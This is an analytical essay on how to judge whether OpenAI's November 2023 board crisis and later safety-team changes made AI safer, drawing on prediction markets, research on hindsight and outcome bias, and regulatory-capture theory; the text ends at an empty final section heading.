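# Judging after the fact whether a governance upheaval made AI safer

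## The crises in question

A governance upheaval is a sudden change in who controls an AI company or its safety work. For example, a board may dismiss the chief executive, the company may dissolve a safety team, or many staff may resign together. In the best-known case, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

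People who followed the events disagree about whether they made AI safer. Some think the board was removed after trying to do its job, and that staff and investors then knew they could overrule the people responsible for restraining the company. Others think four directors acted hastily, nearly destroyed a leading company and made way for more competent successors.

OpenAI is a frontier AI company, one of a handful, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general from lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, Altman and senior colleagues signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction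 from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If they were right about the risk, it matters a good deal who can overrule the company's management.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman would leave his post and the board. The directors had concluded after a review that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

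Four directors made the decision. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also removed Greg Brockman, a co-founder, as board chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and several senior researchers left with him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, had almost no warning, and its shares fell.

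Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return, and on Sunday 19 November he came to the company's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati as chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.

The staff revolt peaked on Monday 20 November. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quoted a letter in which employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for everyone. More than 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when Fox Business obtained the letter. By the end of the day, 747 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*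 (2023). Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, also signed, leaving three directors holding out. Venture capital investors were meanwhile looking into legal action against the board.

The letter's signatories alleged that the remaining executives had asked the board to resign, and that the board had answered that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. This allegation has influenced the argument ever since, but the signatories were trying to remove the directors when they made it.

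The board gave way on Tuesday. Early on Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return with a new initial board (Fortune, 2023). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it, joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new directors promised an independent review of the events. Altman told staff, in a message OpenAI later published, that the company had lost no employees.

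How hard Microsoft pushed for this outcome is still in dispute. The question came up in spring 2026 at a trial in Oakland, where Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, was suing the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. A lawyer for Musk called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, instrumental in Altman's return and in the choice of the new board. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Nadella denied having demanded the return and described an effort to stabilise OpenAI, with contingency plans to hire its staff. Whatever Microsoft intended, its offer meant that staff could quit in protest without ending up unemployed, because they could keep working for Altman at Microsoft.

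### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI's board brought the business to the edge of collapse but, unlike most company boards, did not have to explain itself to shareholders. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donors would give. They created a subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control of it.

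Under this arrangement, investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the first round, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Not for Private Gain later quoted, put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit.

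Altman had presented this to the US Senate as a safeguard. In May 2023, six months before his dismissal, he testified that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

Under these rules the dismissal was an ordinary use of the board's powers. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury in 2026 that nonprofits have no owners, that one of the board's main tasks is to select and evaluate the chief executive, and that the board may properly fire one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). People inside OpenAI seem to have disagreed about this. Shortly after the vote, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told Toner that she had violated her duties as a director. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* objects that she owed her duty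 to humanity at large, not to shareholders.

The remark about destroying the company also looks less strange against this background. The Charter already committed OpenAI to stop competing and start assisting if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, so the mission did not depend on the company's success. But destroying OpenAI in November 2023 would not necessarily have served the mission, because its researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, under a board with no such duty.

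OpenAI's structure gave the directors the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court took that power away. Its weakness was that the directors had no control over the people and resources OpenAI depended on. The researchers could leave, Microsoft supplied much of the computing power, and many employees stood to gain from a pending share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

### Why the board acted

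The directors' motives matter for judging whether the upheaval made AI safer. If they had dismissed Altman because a particular model was dangerous, his return would have brought that danger back, whereas the episode might have had little to do with safety if they had merely fallen out with him.

Several people close to the events said that safety was not the cause. The day after the dismissal, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff that it had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and attributed it to a "breakdown in communications". Axios published the memo in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). But Lightcap had not been part of the decision, and he needed to calm a frightened workforce. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarized publicly in March 2024, is stronger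 evidence. It found that the decision resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Shear was more guarded. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety", and readers immediately began to argue about the word "specific".

The directors said their concerns were honesty and oversight. In video testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, involving Altman's candour and his resistance to the board (Newsday, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, according to RTÉ, and confirmed that he had written them a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Murati, who had not sat on the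 board, told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman rejected these accusations. He called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings", and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News).

Other accounts give safety a more central role. An article in *The Atlantic*, which drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, described Altman as apparently trying to get around safety processes to save time. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises the article, including Sutskever's remark to three directors that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button for AGI". In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation in *The New Yorker*, which the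 blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. According to the investigation, Microsoft made an early ChatGPT model available in India before a mandatory safety review was complete, and Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. McCauley learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting. Farrow and Marantz found an accumulation of small alleged deceptions in Sutskever's files, but no single decisive document.

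These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A director can lose trust in a chief executive over what he says about safety reviews without believing that any product is about to cause harm. Toner described something close to this in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well they worked. The law firm's finding about product safety doesn't contradict her account.

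This seems the most likely reading, though the evidence for it has obvious weaknesses. Most of the testimony came two and a half years later, in a lawsuit brought by a competitor, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute they were describing. Sutskever's memo is better evidence because he wrote it before the dismissal. If this reading is right, Altman's return did not put any known dangerous model back on the market. But new directors would now check his account of the risks, and the effect on safety would depend on how well they did so.

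### The later upheavals

Each later change in OpenAI's control or safety work has reopened the argument about November 2023, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had a crisis of its own. The main events are these:

- May 2024: OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems far more capable than people under human control, after both its leaders had left. The date comes from the technology news site TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).
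- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completed a restructuring. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board, but the company now issues ordinary shares in place of capped returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26% and Microsoft's as roughly 27%.
- July 2026: Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left, and the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader.
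- End of July 2026: OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to a *Financial Times* report that the company disputes.
- By early October 2026: David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called its culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports (October 2026) wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*
- September 2026: the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported this in *AISN #81*.
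- 30 November 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Some of the dates are uncertain too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified that at the end of 2024 she was told Superalignment "would also be disbanded", in The Mendocino Voice's words. A date in May fits better with when the team's leaders left, but a former employee and a news site evidently mean different things by the end of a team.

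### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learn most of what they know about how a frontier company handles risk from two kinds of published document. A safety framework is the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as help with biological weapons or computer attacks, and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model. The company writes both. A reader can learn from them what the rules were and which test results the company chose to report, but usually not who judged a result good enough, who objected, or what the chief executive told the board about it.

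TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached a threshold the company called critical. OpenAI did not say who had made the decision, and the team most closely associated with such decisions had reportedly been split up at the end of July. The slowdown looks from outside like the framework working, but these facts leave that uncertain.

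It is unclear whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. The company told TNW that it had not, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks, but they disagree on whether this arrangement amounts to a team. An outsider could settle that only by knowing how those people work together and whether any of them can stop a release.

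Directors have better access than outsiders, but the India episode suggests that even they can miss a skipped safety review until an employee mentions it. Outsiders tend to learn of such things late and by accident. For example, Murati's and McCauley's sworn accounts of November 2023 became public in May 2026 because Musk had sued.

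## What "made AI safer" means and what can stand in for it

People who disagree about whether the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI made AI safer often mean different things by "safer", so full access to the company's records would not end the argument. They may be talking about OpenAI alone or about every company that builds AI. They may have in mind catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, or everyday harms like fraud and false information. They may expect the effect within a year or within ten. Some mean that the directors decided well given what they knew, while others mean only that things turned out well.

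The departure of safety staff shows how much these answers can differ. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. If the crisis caused some of these departures, which is uncertain, it left OpenAI with fewer people looking for dangers in its models and probably made the company less safe. The field may have lost little, because a researcher who moves to a competitor can do the same work there, as Jan Leike did when he left the Superalignment team for Anthropic. Over one year the main effect might be a gap in OpenAI's research, but over ten it might matter more that former employees could speak in public and that legislators listened. Everyday fraud with ChatGPT would hardly change. We also can't use the departures to judge whether the directors were right to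 act on 17 November, because the directors could not have known who would leave the following spring.

### A bet on the answer

Soon after the dismissal, Jonas Vollmer posted the question *In a year, will we think that Sam Altman leaving OpenAI reduced AI risk?* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that users write. A YES share pays one unit of play money if the answer turns out to be yes, so a price of 0.20 stands for a 20% chance.

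Vollmer planned to poll people he considered trustworthy, offer them the options "reduced" and "increased", and go with the majority. When another user asked who these people were, he said he might survey the people at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. He also clarified that Altman's return would not void the question, which depended on whether the dismissal "set off a chain of events that ultimately reduced/increased AI risk". The staff revolt, the new board and any laws or lawsuits that followed therefore counted too. The question was about results, and one trader reminded another that the market "isn't really about whether the board was right to fire him".

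*Yesterday OpenAI fired its CEO*, a roundup of Manifold's markets written the day after the dismissal, expressed uncertainty about whether it was good or bad for AI risk. An early trade moved the price from 32% to 31%. Later, while the question was still open, the price was 20% and 526 people had traded.

Traders who thought the crisis had reduced risk mostly pointed to its publicity. They argued that it showed regulators that AI companies could not govern themselves, and that it made people listen to safety staff who later left OpenAI and would otherwise have been dismissed as doomsayers. One thought government scrutiny and commercial pressure were both slowing the race towards ever larger models and favouring products that are easier to control. These traders also doubted that the crisis had destroyed much of value. One wrote that the old board would have lost control slowly anyway, and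 that hardly anyone would have noticed.

Traders on the other side looked at what had happened to the people who tried to restrain the company. Altman had come back with more control, and one trader found him much more openly in favour of speed. The episode also set off a wave of criticism in the technology industry against effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. Companies might now avoid appointing directors with such worries or giving boards real powers. One trader thought that if the board had felt less urgency, it might have taken longer to prepare its case or settled for a lighter penalty, such as a pay cut.

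The optimists relied on what governments would do next, though one of them conceded that more scrutiny might not reduce risk. The pessimists relied on what the old board could have achieved by waiting. Neither side could check its main assumption. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) that the verdict also depends on whether one compares the result with OpenAI as it was or with an OpenAI that Altman would have taken over anyway.

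The market's single price covered several readings of "AI risk", because users did not agree on what the term meant. One asked whether it meant extinction, since the crisis might have lowered that risk while raising everyday ones. Another answered that people on Manifold almost always mean catastrophes. A third user would already have answered yes because ChatGPT, under Altman, had filled the web with unreliable text.

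### Whether the new board would look independent

A companion question on Manifold, *Will, in a year, the new OpenAI board appear to be politically independent...*, concerned the board's independence from Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its creator planned to decide by personal judgement, with a council of moderators in case of dispute. The creator would consider whether the board had actual power over OpenAI's direction and used it for interests that Altman and his partners did not control. A board full of Altman's allies would point to NO, and one with many safety advocates might point to YES. If the board and the company had a serious conflict, the answer would depend on who got most of what they wanted.

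This is a better question than Vollmer's because it concerns one institution and comes with examples of what would count. The conflict test is particularly good, since nobody knew how little power the old board had over OpenAI's staff until the directors tried to use it. But the test doesn't help in a year without conflict, when it is hard to tell from outside whether a board agrees with management or is afraid to object.

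Who sits on the board is far easier to settle than whether AI became safer. In Manifold's *Who will be on OpenAI's board of directors one year after Sam Altman's ouster?*, traders at one point gave Altman and D'Angelo a 92% chance each, and anyone could check the result against a list of names. But the list would not show who wins arguments in the boardroom. Another Manifold question, *Is the "Game of Thrones" theory of what happened at OpenAI broadly accurate?*, rested on an anonymous account in which the directors who dismissed Altman had got what they wanted. Vollmer found most of the account plausible, except for the claim that the board had won, and asked whether he should bet YES or NO.

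The board's independence has become more important since then. In autumn 2025, California and Delaware reached agreements with OpenAI that allowed it to restructure. According to Fortune (2025), a key part of those agreements was oversight by Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee. If the board does whatever management wants, the two states are relying on a weak safeguard.

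### Why a poll measures belief

If Vollmer's poll had come out 60 to 40 for "increased", it would have shown what a particular group of people believed in November 2024. Their opinion might be well informed, but most of them would have formed it from the same news reports and from talking to one another, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who had investigated independently. The poll also had no option for "no difference" or "impossible to tell", and a narrow majority would have settled the question just as a unanimous one would.

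The price was even less direct evidence, because traders were betting on what the respondents would think. Someone convinced that the crisis had reduced risk could sensibly bet against it if they expected the respondents to disagree. While selling 1,213 units of NO, one trader told another that the two of them probably agreed about the crisis but hadn't been told whose opinions Vollmer would ask for.

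People who answer such a poll also know what happened next, which affects their judgement in at least two ways. One is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Baruch Fischhoff had students read short accounts of obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had occurred, often falsely. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the events, being told that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they had not been told the outcome, the effect was still 9.2 points.

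Hindsight distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

Later research supports a modest version of this effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reviewed 122 studies and called the effect small, and found that it varied with people's familiarity with the task. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*,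 lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures.

Outcome bias, by contrast, makes people judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but adds about five years to life expectancy. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 to 3, giving it an average of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had the same information in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was wider, 1.81 against 0.45, and it appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

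Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Outsiders are in that position with OpenAI, because they have seen only part of what the directors knew. The reversal of Altman's dismissal within five days is reasonable evidence that the directors had not prepared for a staff revolt. It is poor evidence about whether they had grounds to distrust him, because most of the staff revolted without knowing the directors' reasons.

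Correcting a poll for these biases would be hard because hindsight can shift opinion in either direction. People will blame the crisis less if they come to think the safety researchers would have left anyway, and more if they see the departures as its inevitable result.

### From the boardroom to the harm

If opinions are a poor guide, one has to look at what the company did. An upheaval changes governance, meaning who can dismiss the chief executive and who can stop a release. To make AI safer, it also has to change the company's practices, such as which tests it runs, how long the testers get and whether it holds back a model that fails. Those practices then have to change how models behave, for example how often a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Finally, the change in behaviour has to reduce harm, which also depends on what criminals attempt, what other companies'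 models allow and how well people defend themselves.

An improvement at one of these steps may not lead to an improvement at the next. A company can ignore a rule, as Microsoft reportedly did in India, or test a model for longer and then release it unchanged. As an illustration, if each of the three steps after governance independently had a 60% chance of preserving an improvement, a better board would lead to less harm only about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

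This makes every kind of evidence imperfect. A new director is clearly connected to the upheaval but may have no effect on harm. A fall in AI-assisted fraud matters directly but could have many causes besides OpenAI's board. With catastrophic risk, there will hopefully be no harm to count. People therefore have to use indicators, such as staff retention or a delayed release, to stand in for a risk nobody can observe directly.

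A good indicator meets four conditions:

- Someone measured it before the event. Without an earlier figure, 16 safety researchers could be a steep fall or the usual number, and the Nixon study is a warning against filling the gap from memory.
- It exists for other companies. If every frontier company shortened its testing in the same year, competition is a likelier cause than a change on OpenAI's board.
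- It is costly to fake. A company can set up a committee in an afternoon, while delaying a profitable model costs it money and possibly customers.
- It would differ between the rival explanations. After an upheaval, a company may have corrected itself, changing what it does at some cost. The people whom the overseers were supposed to check may have captured the oversight. Or the company may have reshuffled names and titles while its decisions stayed the same. A new safety committee is about equally likely in all three cases, so its likelihood ratio (how many times more probable it is under one explanation than under another) is close to one, and the news of it should hardly change anyone's mind.

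An indicator can be precise and still be a poor measure of safety. In *OpenAI solves alignment before June 30 2027?* (2023), which opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 20 November 2023, forecasters estimated how likely OpenAI was to announce by that deadline that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning getting AI far more capable than people to do what people intend. They were to assume that Altman would be the next chief executive. The deadline and wording were clear, but OpenAI could make the question resolve YES by issuing a press release, and a careless company might well issue one sooner than a careful one.

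The condition about cost matters because of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If careful AI companies tend to employ more safety researchers, an outsider can learn something about how careful a company is by counting them. Once regulators and journalists start counting, however, a company can raise the number by giving its spam-filter engineers a new job title, without becoming more careful. This can happen without cheating too, because well-meaning managers also put more effort into whatever outsiders count.

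### A question that evidence could settle

Other Manifold questions show how easily wording can be ambiguous. In Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?*, one condition was that a nonprofit board no longer controlled the business. This seemingly factual condition required judgment when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, because the creator had to distinguish a nonprofit that governs a company from one that only owns shares in it. The word "safety" was also ambiguous. Altman announced that month that the nonprofit would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which he said included technical safety as well as economic impact and cybersecurity. On another Manifold question, about whether the nonprofit would fund AI safety, one trader called his statement ambiguous and another took it as a clear YES.

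Astral Codex Ten describes a prediction market on why the board dismissed Altman, in which users kept adding overlapping answers, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", until the individual probabilities meant little. Alexander suggested using a small, fixed set of mutually exclusive answers, including one for everything else. Vollmer's question needed at least a third answer.

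A version of it that evidence could settle might be: "Relative to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did OpenAI handle catastrophic risk more carefully in the two years after 17 November 2023 than in the two years before?" Four measurements would decide it:

- the median number of days for which outside testers had a major new model before its release
- the share of major releases for which the company published a full safety report the same day
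- the share of its public safety promises falling due in each period that it kept on time
- how often its latest model at the end of each period gave dangerous help on a fixed set of requests, which an outside laboratory wrote in advance and kept secret

The answer would be "more carefully" if at least three of these improved by more at OpenAI than at both competitors, "less carefully" if at least three did worse at OpenAI than at both, and "no clear change" otherwise. Any figure OpenAI refused to disclose would count against it, so the company could not gain by hiding a bad one. Keeping the requests secret protects the last measurement from Goodhart's law, and a company would find it hard to fake all four.

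This version is much narrower than Vollmer's because it leaves out the rest of the field, everyday harm and effects that take ten years to appear. Each company released only a few major models in the period, so a single unusual release could change the result. A change at OpenAI alone might also have a cause other than the dismissal. Judging whether the directors decided well would need a separate test, perhaps one in which people who don't know the story read an anonymised account of what the board knew and say what they would have done.

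Anyone writing such a question about OpenAI now also knows much of what happened after 2023 and could choose measurements to suit one side. Aiyer and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem, since researchers who see their data first can choose the analysis that makes their results look best. Two members of the team independently wrote analysis plans before collecting any data, and the team then followed the strictest combination of the two. A critic and a defender of OpenAI's old board could draw up the measurements in the same way. Anthropic announced the delay to its next model only on 30 November 2026, so people who disagree about its crisis could still agree on what to measure before any of them knows the results.

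## Telling self-correction from capture and from a reshuffle

Suppose all four measurements indicated that OpenAI became more careful about catastrophic risk after November 2023 than its competitors did. The reason would still matter, because it affects how long the improvement will last. A company that found a fault and fixed it may keep the fix when it becomes expensive. If the company improved only because a chief executive whom nobody can overrule felt cautious for two years, the improvement could end whenever he changes his mind.

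To tell the three rival explanations apart, an observer needs exact definitions:

- Self-correction: the company finds a fault in how it handles risk and changes what it does, at some cost to itself. A new policy that alters no decision doesn't count, and neither does a change the company would have made for profit anyway.
- Capture: the people or interests that oversight was meant to check gain control of the oversight. At OpenAI this would mainly mean Altman, but also investors such as Microsoft and employees who own shares.
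- Reshuffle: names, titles and committees change while decisions about risk stay as they were.

Capture and a reshuffle can overlap, because capture concerns who controls the oversight while a reshuffle concerns whether decisions changed. For example, Altman could control a new board that keeps approving what the old one approved. Here, that case counts as capture, and "reshuffle" means that decisions didn't change and control didn't pass to the people being overseen. An observer should also consider that none of the three explanations may be right, since a company can become less careful just because experienced people leave.

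If one of the explanations is right, an observer would expect to see roughly the following:

| | Self-correction | Capture | Reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Directors get information that hasn't passed through the chief executive, and sometimes overrule him | The chief executive or investors choose the directors, and those who object leave | New directors sit on new committees and approve what the old ones would have approved |
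| Safety staff | People who pointed out the fault stay and gain authority | Critics leave or lose access to the directors | Teams get new names and managers but keep about the same people and resources |
| Releases | The company holds some models back for longer than it used to | Objections no longer delay commercially important releases | Testing and timing stay about the same |
| Promises | The company makes specific promises and keeps them when that is expensive | The company weakens or drops promises that would restrain it | The company makes new promises and works as before, which researchers call decoupling |

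### What it takes to prove capture

Political scientists and economists have studied capture for decades, mostly in government agencies, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars diagnose it far too readily. One of their examples is a letter from 1892, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' views and shield them from harsher laws. His letter was only a prediction, and he was not a neutral observer, yet scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. Any prediction made in 2024 that Altman would come to dominate OpenAI's new board is the same kind of evidence.

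Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- set out a model of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
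- show that the industry deliberately pursued this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Evidence of a motive or a benefit is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some. An agency may also do what an industry wants because the public wants the same thing, or because the agency has good reason to consider the industry's circumstances. In his chapter of the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter complains mainly that earlier research often found decisions that matched an industry's wishes but seldom ruled out such innocent reasons. The standard is so demanding that Carpenter and Moss think no case fully meets it. They think the agency that once controlled which airlines could fly which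 routes in the United States comes closest, but even there they consider the evidence of the industry's intent and action incomplete.

Some of this changes when the body is a company's own board. Directors at most companies are supposed to look after the shareholders, so it makes little sense to accuse investors of capturing them. The idea of capture applies to OpenAI because its directors had a duty to humanity that came before profit. That duty is also a starting point for the model of the public interest, but "benefiting humanity" is too vague to test, and both sides claimed it in November 2023. A more usable version might be that OpenAI should not release an AI model that exceeds the company's published risk thresholds until working safeguards are in place.

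Ordinary contact is weaker evidence of capture in a boardroom than in a regulatory agency. Chief executives routinely suggest directors, brief them and sit beside them at meetings, whereas it would be a scandal if an airline helped pick its own regulators. A shift in policy is also harder to show because boards meet in private, while agencies publish their rules.

By this standard, the events of November 2023 don't establish capture. Fortune (2024) described Altman as returning "empowered by a new board", and he, the staff and the investors clearly acted deliberately and got what they wanted. But they demonstrably caused only a change of directors. Calling this capture also requires evidence that OpenAI's decisions about risk then moved away from the mission, and that evidence can only come from what the company did afterwards.

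### A loyal board that delays a release

Suppose every director owes their seat to Altman, and the board delays a profitable model for three months because testers found it could help someone make a pathogen. Is the board captured?

Whether the directors were captured depends on what would have happened if Altman had objected to the delay. If he wanted it too, the directors did not have to choose between him and the mission, so the episode gives an outsider no evidence of which they would have chosen. If he fought the delay and lost, they were not captured, regardless of who appointed them. The outcome of a real disagreement is much better evidence of control than the directors' loyalties or how they were appointed.

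The delay is still a good sign about OpenAI's conduct. It would count as self-correction if OpenAI had found that it used to release such models too early, and its old practice would have released this one without the delay. So it is better to judge conduct and control separately, for example as "more careful, control unknown", than to give the case a single label.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, a special interest makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. In strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it completely. A loyal board that sometimes delays dangerous models is at worst weakly captured, and adding some independent directors might be enough to fix it. If the board never stops anything but its existence reassures regulators,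 its powers should probably go to someone else.

In the opposite case, an independent board studies a dangerous model and approves it by mistake. This is a failure of oversight, possibly a terrible one, but it is not capture.

### How much a piece of evidence counts

Most of the evidence about OpenAI fits more than one explanation, so it matters how much better the evidence fits one than another (its likelihood ratio). To update, an observer multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

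Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. An observer starts by giving self-correction, capture and reshuffle one chance in three each. The company then commissions an inquiry into its crisis and does not publish the full findings. The observer thinks that a self-correcting company would keep them private 40% of the time, because lawyers advise caution, and that a captured or reshuffled company would do so 80% of the time. Multiplying and rescaling gives:

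- self-correction: 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 20%
- capture: 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 40%
- reshuffle: 0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 40%

The secrecy is twice as likely under capture as under self-correction, so it is modest evidence for capture over self-correction. It doesn't help distinguish capture from a reshuffle, because it is equally likely under both.

Now the observer reads two more articles, one in which employees complain that the company published so little and one in which a former director does. The probability of self-correction should stay near 20%, because people will complain about secrecy whatever the reason for it, so the complaints add almost nothing once the observer has counted the secrecy. Treating each article as a new piece of evidence with the same probabilities would wrongly lower the figure to about 6% (0.4³ against 0.8³ for each of the others). For each new item, the observer has to ask how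 probable it is given the explanation *and* everything already counted.

Three directors left OpenAI, people acceptable to Altman replaced them, and his critics lost their votes. These changes were all parts of one settlement, so they are not three independent signs of capture. Toner's and McCauley's doubts about Altman's honesty are also not fully independent of Sutskever's, since he had collected evidence for the directors before they acted.

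Two kinds of evidence are especially useful in process tracing, a method political scientists use to explain single cases. The first is a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to stay in contention. A murder suspect who was in another country that day is innocent, but being in town hardly incriminates him. The second is a smoking gun, which strongly supports an explanation if found but doesn't rule it out if missing. Finding one in the suspect's hand is nearly enough to convict him, but if he doesn't have one, he may have thrown it away.

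For capture at OpenAI, a reasonable hoop test is whether Altman or his allies had a say in who would oversee him. A smoking gun would be a message in which he asked for a particular director because that person would approve releases the old board might block. For self-correction, the hoop test is whether the company identified anything wrong with how it had handled risk, and a smoking gun might be minutes showing that directors held back a lucrative model over Altman's objections. For a reshuffle, the hoop test is whether testing and release decisions look about the same before and after. A smoking gun for a reshuffle is hard to imagine, because showing that nothing changed takes many observations.

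### Counting the directors who came after Altman

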